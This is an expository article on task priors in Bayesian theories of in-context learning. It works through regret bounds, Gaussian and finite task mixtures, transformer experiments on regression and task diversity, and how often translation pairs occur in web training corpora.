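# Task priors in in-context learning theory and the tasks implicit in web text

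## What is a task prior, and why do theories of in-context learning need one?

In-context learning is the improvement of a trained model at a task from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. Researchers mostly study it in large language models: neural networks that learn, in a long first stage of training (pretraining), to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, in text that comes largely from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, brought the ability to wide notice. A user who wants French words in English can type

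maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

and the model continues with "dog". The example comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Such an input is a few-shot prompt: some solved cases, then an unsolved one. GPT-3's developers typically used 10 to 100 solved cases, as many as the model's input could hold. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) was 81.5 with no solved case, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

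Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, and that such lists look little like ordinary prose. One family of theories explains this ability by assuming that each training sequence comes from some hidden task. Predicting the sequence well requires working out which task it is, and a network that has learned to do this in training can also do it on a user's examples. Expressing this idea mathematically requires a task prior, which specifies which tasks exist and how often each occurs.

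*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 to show why a task prior is needed. The next number is 5 if the rule is counting, but 29 if the rule is n⁴ − 10n³ + 35n² − 49n + 24, which fits the four given numbers equally well. 5 is the better forecast only given a prior judgement that counting is the more common rule, which a network can learn from the frequencies in its training data.

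### Tasks, priors and posteriors

A task t is the hidden rule or parameter that, once fixed, determines the distribution of a sequence, written p(x | t). The task prior p(t), or task distribution, is the probability distribution from which the task of each training sequence comes. Its support is the set of tasks to which it gives positive probability, or positive density where tasks vary continuously. After n tokens of context, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each task given what has appeared so far:

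p(t | x₁…xₙ) ∝ p(t) · p(x₁…xₙ | t)

The posterior predictive is the forecast obtained by averaging the tasks' forecasts, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) = Σₜ p(t | x₁…xₙ) · p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ, t)

With continuous tasks an integral replaces the sum.

Someone secretly picks one of two coins and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, the same pair used in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each coin has prior probability 1/2, so before the first flip the posterior predictive for heads is 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the probability that the 0.8 coin was picked rises to 0.8, and the forecast of heads on the next flip becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second head raises the forecast to 0.76 and a third to 0.79. The formula stays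 the same as the context grows. The forecast never exceeds 0.8, even if every flip is heads, because the prior includes no coin with a stronger bias towards heads.

### Why training on log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Language models are trained to minimise log loss and do not apply Bayes' rule explicitly. The loss on each token in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Summed over a sequence x, the loss is −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence.

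Suppose the training data arise in two steps, first a draw of a task from the prior and then a draw of a sequence from the task. The network receives only the sequence. Taken over all tasks, sequences therefore follow the mixture

p(x) = Σₜ p(t) · p(x | t)

The task appears nowhere in the loss, so training needs no task labels. Now compare the average loss of any predictor q with the average loss of the mixture itself:

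E[−ln q(x)] − E[−ln p(x)] = E[ln (p(x) / q(x))] = KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 0

The last quantity is the KL divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, which measures how fast they can be told apart from data. It is zero only when q and p are the same, so the mixture is the unique best predictor on average. Dividing p(x₁…xₙ₊₁) by p(x₁…xₙ) gives the mixture's prediction for the next token, which is exactly the posterior predictive above. This is why the posterior predictive under the true task prior is called the Bayes-optimal predictor.

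Ortega and colleagues set out this argument in 2019 for networks with memory in general. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) name the two conditions under which a real network reaches the optimum. Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the mixture's forecasts (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence). They also prove that a predictor that ignores everything earlier in the sequence cannot in general approximate the mixture, however flexible it is otherwise, because the posterior weights depend on the history.

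Both conditions can nearly hold in small cases. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on ten-flip sequences from coins of random bias. The exact Bayesian forecast for these sequences depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. Although nobody had programmed the network to count, a plot of its internal states showed a grid closely resembling the grid of those two counts, with different orders of the same flips leading to nearly the same place.

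The derivation does not specify where the prior comes from. Expected log loss is minimized by using whatever mixture of tasks generated the training data as the prior. A theory that calls a network's in-context predictions optimal, too slow or biased must specify the prior used for comparison.

### What not knowing the task can cost

Regret is the extra prediction loss compared with a predictor that knows the task. For the mixture it has a simple ceiling, which Genewein and colleagues derive in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Every term in the sum that defines the mixture is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for the task t that is actually at work:

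p(x) ≥ p(t) · p(x | t)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

−ln p(x) − (−ln p(x | t)) ≤ ln (1 / p(t))

The left side is the total regret on the sequence x. It is at most ln(1/p(t)) for every sequence, not just on average. Because this bound doesn't depend on the sequence's length n, the regret per token shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

With the two coins, the ceiling is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If the secret coin is the 0.8 coin and the first three flips are heads, the mixture's regret is 0.47 on the first flip, 0.16 on the second and 0.05 on the third, for a total of 0.68. More heads would bring the total closer to the ceiling but never past it. If the 0.8 coin had a prior of one in a thousand instead of one half, the ceiling would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, so making the task 500 times rarer raises the ceiling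 only tenfold.

For a task outside the support, p(t) = 0, so the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. If the secret coin is in fact fair, a predictor that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 never settles on 0.5. Its forecast swings between values near 0.2 and values near 0.8 as heads or tails pull ahead, and in the long run it loses about 0.22 nats per flip compared with someone who knows the coin is fair. This is called misspecification, which means that no process the predictor's model allows matches the one that generates the data.

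A continuous prior gives every single task probability zero, even where the density is positive, so comparing the mixture with the true task alone gives no useful bound on forecast error. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the standard solution, which is to compare the mixture with a small neighbourhood of the true task. Under mild smoothness assumptions, the accumulated forecast error, measured as a distance between the mixture's forecasts and the true ones, stays below the logarithm of one over the prior density at the true task, plus a term that grows like ln n, where n is the number of tokens. The total is no longer bounded as n grows, but the average error per token still goes to zero.

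### Gaussian vectors, finite lists and known noise

Nobody chose a task prior for GPT-3 or its successors. Genewein and colleagues (2025) write that today's leading models are trained in this way only implicitly, on samples from an unknown and complex distribution of data generators. To prove theorems or run controlled experiments, researchers have to replace that distribution with a known one, and three choices have become common.

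Garg and colleagues popularised the Gaussian task prior, in which a task is a weight vector w with 20 entries, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Input vectors are drawn the same way, and the output for an input x is w·x, with no noise. Each sequence lists inputs with their outputs, and the network has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) from scratch on these sequences, without any text, and drew a new w for each of the roughly 32 million training prompts. They used squared error rather than log loss, which changes the optimal prediction only slightly, from the full posterior predictive distribution to its mean.

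If the Gaussian prior described pretraining data, every sequence would contain the same kind of problem and differ from the others only in its parameters. Those parameters would vary smoothly around an average, with no favoured direction and no clusters. The same task would practically never occur twice, and any task could occur, though extreme ones would be very rare.

A finite task mixture puts all the probability on a fixed list of tasks. Garg and colleagues ran an early version with only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) studies how many tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can handle new ones. Its transformers were trained on M weight vectors and tested on new vectors drawn from a Gaussian. Applying a finite mixture to text assumes that a fixed list of tasks exists, that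 every task on it recurs in many documents, and that pretraining data contain nothing else. The prior-mass bound then covers every task on the list and no others.

The remaining idealization concerns noise in the examples. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) kept the Gaussian weight vectors but added an independent, normally distributed error to each output, with mean zero and a fixed variance. Because the form of the noise is known, the Bayes-optimal predictor has an exact formula: ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. The right size of the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. Applied to real data, this model assumes that mistakes and odd labels are independent of one another, have the same spread around the true rule in every document, and are not biased in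 any direction.

Under all three choices, each sequence also has one task from beginning to end, and the tasks of different sequences are independent draws from the same prior.

### Documents as a mixture of hidden Markov models

In Garg's experiments, the network trains on regression sequences, which have the same form as the prompts it later receives, so it is trained directly to learn from examples. Pretraining on documents is different, and Xie and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to cover that case. Topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation, which sorts documents by subject, had long given each document its own hidden variables. Xie and colleagues used a similar structure to explain in-context learning.

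"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models the task as a "concept" θ with a prior p(θ). Each document is generated by drawing a concept and then running a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits one visible token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. For example, a Wikipedia biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while another concept would arrange the same words in a different order. To predict the next token of a document, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences.

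Unlike a pretraining document, a prompt joins several short, independent examples that share one concept θ*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Yet biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name, so the whole prompt is improbable under the pretraining distribution. The theoretical question is whether the posterior still concentrates on θ* despite these unnatural joins.

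In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, the weight of a rival concept relative to θ* after n examples is the ratio of their priors multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the rival and θ*. If r converges to a negative value for every rival, the rivals' weights vanish exponentially and the posterior predictive converges to the prediction under θ*. Each join between examples adds a bounded error to r, while each token inside an example adds evidence, so longer examples help. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as n grows, provided that θ* is distinguishable from all its rivals. They tested this result on GINC, a small artificial dataset.

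The proof assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining documents, and that the delimiter is not much likelier under one concept than under another. The exact fit is an important assumption. In The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Gabriel Poesia objects that a network could reach the best possible error rate without behaving like the Bayesian predictor in general. The KL argument answers part of this objection, because log loss scores the whole predicted distribution and not only the top guess. But the loss weights sequences by how often they occur, and few-shot prompts are improbable, so a network could have a nearly perfect pretraining loss and still deviate from the mixture on those prompts.

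Applied to web text, the model implies that each document is governed throughout by one concept, which is a pattern of what tends to follow what. The concept a user has in mind when writing a prompt must already govern some of the documents in the corpus. Ferenc Huszár observes in the same article that the task in the prompt is then closer to completing a sequence from a few samples than to classification, because the answer "Polish" is the token likely to come next in a biography.

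## What follows from Gaussian task vectors and finite lists of tasks?

In linear regression, the optimal predictor has an exact formula under both the Gaussian task prior and the finite task mixture. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on regression sequences and compare its answer to a prompt with the answer from each formula.

### Two optimal estimators

Suppose each output is w·x plus normal noise with variance σ², and the context holds k solved examples. Let X be the matrix with the k inputs as its rows and y the list of k outputs. If the prior over w is a standard normal distribution, the posterior mean of w is the ridge regression estimate

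ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I is the penalty on large weights, and its influence fades as examples accumulate.

If the prior instead gives equal probability to M listed vectors w₁…w_M, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the list:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The weight of a listed vector falls exponentially with its squared error on the examples. This estimator is called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). Both formulas need the true noise variance.

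A one-dimensional case shows how much dMMSE and ridge can differ. The list is {1, −1}, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true weight is 0.5, which is not on the list. For simplicity, every example is x = 1, y = 0.5. After one example, the squared errors of the two listed weights are 0.25 and 2.25, which favours the weight 1 by e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so dMMSE gives 0.96. Ridge gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. With more examples, ridge tends to 0.5 while dMMSE tends to 1, where its error is 0.5, the same as that of its guess of 0 before the first example.

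The list of tasks helps a lot when it includes the true task. If the true weight is 1 and every example is x = 1, y = 1, the dMMSE estimate is 0.999 after one example. The ridge estimate is 0.80 after one example and takes 25 to reach 0.99.

The same thing happens in more dimensions. When the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a listed vector's expected squared error on an example is σ² plus its squared distance from the true vector. As examples accumulate, dMMSE therefore converges to the listed vector nearest to the true vector.

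### A mixture of Gaussians

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) study a prior that lies between the list and the single Gaussian. They replace each point on the list with a Gaussian distribution over similar tasks, which they call a task group. Each group also has its own typical inputs, so the questions in a prompt are evidence about the group even before any answer appears. Like the prior, the posterior is a mixture of Gaussians, and it has a closed form.

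Examples change this posterior by altering the probability of each group, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and by moving the centre of each group towards the data, which they call shifting. The predictor retrieves a task it already had when re-weighting dominates, and learns a new one when shifting dominates.

The one-dimensional case makes the order of events visible. Put a cloud with standard deviation 0.1 around each of 1 and −1, keep the examples at x = 1, y = 0.5, and leave out the evidence from the inputs. The three priors then give these estimates:

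| Examples | List {1, −1} | Clouds around 1 and −1 | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When the prior is a set of clouds, the estimate moves to the nearest cloud almost as fast as dMMSE does, then takes hundreds of examples to reach the right answer. Narrower clouds make this second step slower.

If the group that dominates first is a poor match, the error can rise before it falls. Lin and Lee prove that this "early ascent" occurs when the groups are narrow enough and the misleading task gives worse predictions than having no examples. They suggest that it explains why GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed such dips to the unfamiliar format of few-shot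 prompts, and the LAMBADA figures alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. But Lin and Lee also give an example of the wrong skill dominating, in which they gave GPT-3.5 a question in English, its Korean translation, and a second English question. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

Their theory also predicts the reverse pattern, in which examples of an altered rule first help a model retrieve the familiar rule and later teach it the altered one. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 examples of a biased version of addition. Its error rate measured against ordinary addition fell from 75.0% with no examples to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with sixteen. Its error rate measured against the biased rule fell from 100% to 16.8%.

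These results fit the idea that retrieval comes before learning. They provide little evidence for or against Gaussian clouds, because any prior that strongly favours ordinary addition and leaves some probability for the altered rule predicts the same curve. Lin and Lee list the difference between linear regression and the tasks of real language models as a limitation of their framework.

### The task diversity threshold

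Lin and Lee assume a predictor that is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, by Raventós, Paul and colleagues, tests whether a trained transformer reaches that optimum.

Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions and trained a transformer only on those. Each training sequence used one vector from the list, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25, and held up to 16 examples. The main network had 8 layers and saw 128 million sequences. They then tested it on vectors from the list and on new ones from the same normal distribution. dMMSE is the best possible predictor for the training data, and ridge regression is the best for new vectors.

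With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the transformer's error closely tracked that of dMMSE. It did as well as possible on listed tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved away from that of dMMSE and towards that of ridge on both listed and new tasks. It became much better than dMMSE on new tasks but slightly worse on listed ones, so it was no longer fully minimising its training loss.

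More training data on the same list of tasks moves the transformer back towards dMMSE only if the list is short enough. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, and separately doubled the number of training steps. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge, as one would expect, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more it moved them closer to ridge. The task diversity threshold lies between these two values, and it was in the same place for both ways of adding data. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task the gradual change would become sharp.

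Their tests on intermediate tasks show the same change. They built new tasks halfway between two listed ones, far from either. On these new tasks, the transformer did no better than dMMSE with 2⁵ training tasks, did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge with 2¹⁰, and matched ridge with 2¹⁵.

A vague memory of a long task list does not account for the transformer's performance. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each listed vector with a Gaussian distribution centered on it, as in Lin and Lee's prior, and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this smoothed version of dMMSE.

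The threshold depends on the set-up. It was about 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, so it grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

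Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning. This is compatible with the Bayesian predictor being optimal, because training in these experiments did not reach the optimum.

### How many tasks a simple model needs

A theorem about a much simpler network helps explain why a finite number of tasks can be enough. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, analyse a single layer of linear attention, a stripped-down relative of the layers in a transformer. With some of its parameters fixed at zero, the layer amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt:

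prediction = x · (Γ Xᵀy / k)

Here training has to learn Γ, a matrix of step sizes with d² entries for a problem in d dimensions. Wu and colleagues draw T tasks from a Gaussian prior and use each for one training step. They bound the excess error over the best possible Γ by two terms. One shrinks exponentially as training proceeds, and the other is proportional to an effective dimension divided by T/log T. The effective dimension is at most d², so the bound is about d²/T in the worst case, but the effective dimension can be far smaller when the inputs vary mostly along a few directions.

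Wu and colleagues also prove that the best Γ nearly matches optimally tuned ridge regression when test prompts are about as long as the training prompts. If the lengths differ a lot, the layer can do noticeably worse, because Γ is tuned to the training length.

Wu and colleagues describe their bound as consistent with the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but the support is limited because the layer they analyse cannot memorise the list of tasks. Its prediction is linear in y, whereas the weights in dMMSE are exponential functions of y, so no choice of Γ turns the layer into dMMSE. The theorem gives the number of tasks needed to estimate a general rule when memorising the list is impossible. A full transformer can memorise the list, at least when it is short, and why it stops doing so remains an open question.

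### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer that question by applying Bayes' rule a second time, to whole predictors. They consider two candidates. The memorizing predictor uses the list of training tasks as its prior, and the generalizing predictor uses the distribution from which the list came. In regression these are dMMSE and ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two, and give the log odds of memorizing over generalizing after N training steps as

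log odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average training loss. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, after both complexities are raised to the power β. True complexity is the length of the shortest program, which is uncomputable, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data. Most of the memorizing predictor's complexity comes from its stored list of tasks, since 2¹⁵ vectors in 8 dimensions contain 262,144 numbers, while the ridge formula needs no stored tasks.

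Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the transformer behaves like ridge. Memorizing has the lower training loss, so as N grows the first term catches up and the transformer moves towards dMMSE. Other researchers had already observed that the ability to solve new tasks can appear and then fade, a pattern known as transient generalization. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

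N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

A longer list raises ΔK. It also lowers ΔL, because the two predictors agree more closely on the training tasks as the list fills the space. Both changes delay the switch, and N* grows faster than the number of tasks. With a long enough list, no practical training run would reach the switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, and tested the fitted model on regression, classification, and estimating the contents of an urn from repeated draws. In regression, the model's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs, on average. Fitting wider networks required a smaller complexity penalty β. These networks also memorised more, which agrees with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

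The fit is impressive, but it required a correction in three of the classification conditions. The compression estimate there failed to capture the network's tendency to memorize, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing code by five. They also fitted the model to sequences from the training tasks and left predictions on new tasks to later work.

Raventós and colleagues reported that, above the threshold, further training only moved transformers closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false. In their runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks, predictions moved closer to both estimators but approached dMMSE faster, and the group expects that with enough training the predictions would eventually turn away from ridge. The formula makes a late turn plausible, but the experiments do not yet establish it, because the group did not observe one at these task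 counts and used far fewer tasks than the 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ at which the original network crossed over.

Wurgaft and colleagues also object to the label "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the distribution the listed tasks were drawn from, and a Bayesian learner whose prior favours simple predictors can be right to choose it. Whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian then depends on which prior is meant and what it is a prior over. The drawback of this broader definition is that almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some prior. The account is still testable because Wurgaft and colleagues fixed the form of the complexity penalty and checked the predictions on training runs they had not used for fitting.

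### Tasks from outside the training region

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied test tasks from outside the region used in training. They used weight vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They drew training vectors only from a cap around one pole, then tested the transformer on vectors from the whole sphere. They varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180°, at which point the cap covers the whole sphere.

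Below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on task vectors pointing almost directly away from the pole. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap cannot do this. Its prior assigns zero density to vectors outside the cap, so for those tasks it can at best use the nearest vector inside. As in the threshold experiment, the transformers solved new tasks because they had not reached the optimum for their training distribution.

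In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the striking success on the far side came after training on nearly all of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues answer this kind of concern by noting that the transition stays near 120° in as few as 3 dimensions, where the cap covers 75%. They also found some success outside caps of 45° and larger, and a 45° cap covers less than 1% of the sphere in 10 dimensions.

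Goddard and colleagues compared the effects of the number and spread of tasks by training 480 models on lists of 4 to 2,048 task vectors from spherical caps of different sizes. Models trained on few tasks failed on new ones even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could solve new tasks inside it but not outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve new tasks across the whole sphere. Task diversity therefore depends on how much the tasks vary as well as how many there are.

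Transitions of this kind also appeared in a classification problem, at about 135°. In regression with a small nonlinear function, they appeared at about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the parameters, so the angle is not always 120°. Goddard and colleagues also cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test vectors at right angles to every training vector, and work by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which transformers mostly failed when the relation between inputs and outputs was of a new kind.

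### Two modes inside one network

The experiments so far test which predictor a transformer resembles. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined the network's internals and found that it can contain both predictors. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression and on Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it). Three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the remaining 10%.

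The "task vectors" here are directions in the network's internal activations, not the weight vectors of regression. The task vector of a task is the average activation on long sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. On sequences from known tasks, the activations in the middle layers were close to a weighted average of task vectors, and the weights in that average closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. Researchers can therefore observe retrieval from a list of tasks in the network's activations.

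When training had included enough rare tasks, the activations on entirely new tasks were almost at right angles to all the task vectors. They instead encoded statistics of the current context, such as how often each face of the die had come up. Yan and colleagues then suppressed the task-vector directions and the remaining directions separately. In regression, suppressing the task vectors removed 84% of the improvement from context on the common tasks and did not worsen performance on new ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 85% of the improvement on new tasks and 3% on the common ones.

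A single network can thus behave as if it had a short list for frequent tasks and a broad prior for everything else, which makes it harder to name one prior that the model has learned. The order in which the two behaviours appear also changes. Yan and colleagues saw retrieval first and learning later, whereas the transformers of Wurgaft and colleagues started with the general rule and memorised afterwards. Retrieval probably came first for Yan and colleagues because a list of three very common tasks is short and reduces the loss at once, so the trade-off between loss and complexity favours it early.

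Yan and colleagues also tested what causes the change as the number of rare tasks grows. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the network only delayed the change. These results suggest that the cause is too little data per task rather than the network running out of capacity.

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Prompts for familiar tasks, such as giving antonyms, moved towards the matching task vector as more examples were added, while prompts for unnatural variants of those tasks stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. One model, Gemma-3-4B, did not fit this pattern. They did not intervene on these models, so this part of the evidence is only observational.

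### The case for toy priors

Theorists use these priors because the optimal predictor can be computed exactly, which lets them measure how far a model departs from it, and not because they believe web text consists of regression problems. Raventós and colleagues make this argument by comparing their work with an earlier image classification study by Kirsch and colleagues, which also found that in-context learning emerged as the number of training tasks grew. That result could have meant only that a large training set resembles the full range of tasks. In regression, Raventós and colleagues could compute dMMSE, the optimal predictor for the same list of training tasks, and show that it still failed on new tasks where the transformer succeeded.

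Lin and Lee defend their choice of regression in a similar way. They grant that the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues capture features of real text that regression lacks, such as long-range dependence. But those models have no closed-form optimal prediction, which is needed to analyze in detail how examples shift the prediction.

The defence holds for claims about training and networks. If a transformer departs from the optimum in a problem this simple, we cannot assume that a language model reaches the optimum for its far more complicated data. But the defence does not hold for claims about which tasks a language model can learn, because those claims depend on the tasks in its training data.

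### What depends on the Gaussian and the list

The ridge formula, Lin and Lee's closed-form posterior, and the task-count bound of Wu and colleagues hold only for Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise. The behaviour above the threshold depends less on these assumptions. When Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the transformer approached the optimal estimator for that prior instead of ridge.

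dMMSE fails on new tasks because its prior contains only a finite list of tasks. A predictor whose prior has even a little density everywhere can learn new tasks, though the case of the clouds around 1 and −1 shows that this can take hundreds of examples. The claim that a Bayesian predictor cannot learn a task absent from its training data therefore holds only for tasks with zero prior probability.

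The thresholds of 2¹⁴ tasks and 120° are specific to particular dimensions, noise levels and networks. The first is also a count of tasks that are equally common and share no components. When a few tasks make up most of the data, or when tasks share components, the number of tasks, M, is not enough to measure diversity.

Some conclusions don't depend on assuming either Gaussian task vectors or a finite list of tasks. For example, the posterior predictive is optimal for any task distribution. The finding that transformers may settle on a simpler rule than the optimal one for their training tasks is empirical, but it has appeared with regression vectors, urns, dice, Markov chains and classification.

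In all five, the researchers drew the list of tasks from a distribution with a short description, so the network always had a compact general rule to find. Yan and colleagues also tried a case where the context has no compact summary. They hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens, so that predicting the next bracket could depend on one arbitrarily far back. The small transformer reached nearly the lowest possible loss, but its activations encoded the whole bracket history and did not reduce to a task vector plus the latest tokens. They leave open which natural data have a compact summary. Raventós and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for language, which is that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks at all, let alone how to measure their diversity.

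## Does web text contain anything like a task distribution?

Sorting a corpus into tasks is easy if anything may count as a task. Give every document a task of its own, set the prior probability of that task to the probability of the document, and let the task produce that document with certainty. In the sum over tasks, every term except the document's own is then zero:

Σₜ p(t) · p(x | t) = p(x) · 1 = p(x)

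Any distribution over documents, even random strings of letters, can be described as a mixture of tasks, either by giving each document its own task or by using a single task with prior probability 1 that generates the whole corpus. The claim that web text is a mixture of tasks is therefore always true, and by itself it implies nothing about in-context learning. With one task per document, the task's prior probability p(t) equals the document's probability p(x), so the upper bound on regret, ln(1/p(t)), equals −ln p(x), the entire loss on the document. With a single task, there is no uncertainty about the task for the context to reduce.

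The claim is informative only if the tasks meet three further conditions. The same rule must recur across documents, so that its prior probability is far higher than that of any one document. The rule must also recur within a document, or a model gains little from inferring it. Finally, the parts of the document must be nearly independent of one another given the rule, so that each part provides new evidence about the rule, as each example in a few-shot prompt does.

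A French–English word list meets all of these conditions. Many websites carry such lists, and each list holds many pairs. Once a reader knows what kind of list it is, seeing the entry for "chat" does little to help them predict the entry for "maison". A detective novel shares conventions with other novels, but its last chapter depends on its first in ways that a reader could not predict from the conventions of the genre.

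### Tasks that recur across documents

The idea that web text is full of tasks goes back to GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that a translation training example can be written as one string containing an instruction, an English text and a French text. Supervised training scores only the prediction of the French text, but language modelling scores the prediction of the whole string, so a model that predicts the string as well as possible also translates as well as possible. The researchers called it speculation that real web pages contain enough such strings.

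Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 8 million documents linked from well-rated Reddit posts, and found translations scattered through it. One article quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Another gives the wording of a French patent notice, followed by its English meaning. The researchers had filtered out non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. Yet when given a few example pairs, GPT-2 translated French into English with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations, out of 100) of 11.5. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 at the time. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than swapping words one by one with a dictionary.

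Web writers label summaries "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). When Radford and colleagues added this label after news articles, GPT-2's average score for overlap with human summaries rose from 15.0 to 21.4. GPT-2 still summarised poorly, barely beating three sentences picked at random from the article. But the label could hardly have raised the score unless it had introduced summaries in many different training documents.

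Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, counted the translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They split the 780 billion tokens of data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one. One program labelled the language of each token, and another compared the meanings of sentences in English and in 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. These pieces held more than 30 million translation pairs, with thousands for every language and over a million for each of the most common ones.

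Bilingual text often contains no translation. Briakou and colleagues read a sample of 100 English–French pieces and found translations in 20 and related content, such as a summary in the other language, in another 20. In 55, the two languages carried different content, as when a page cites a French book title or shows two unrelated texts side by side. The remaining five were program errors.

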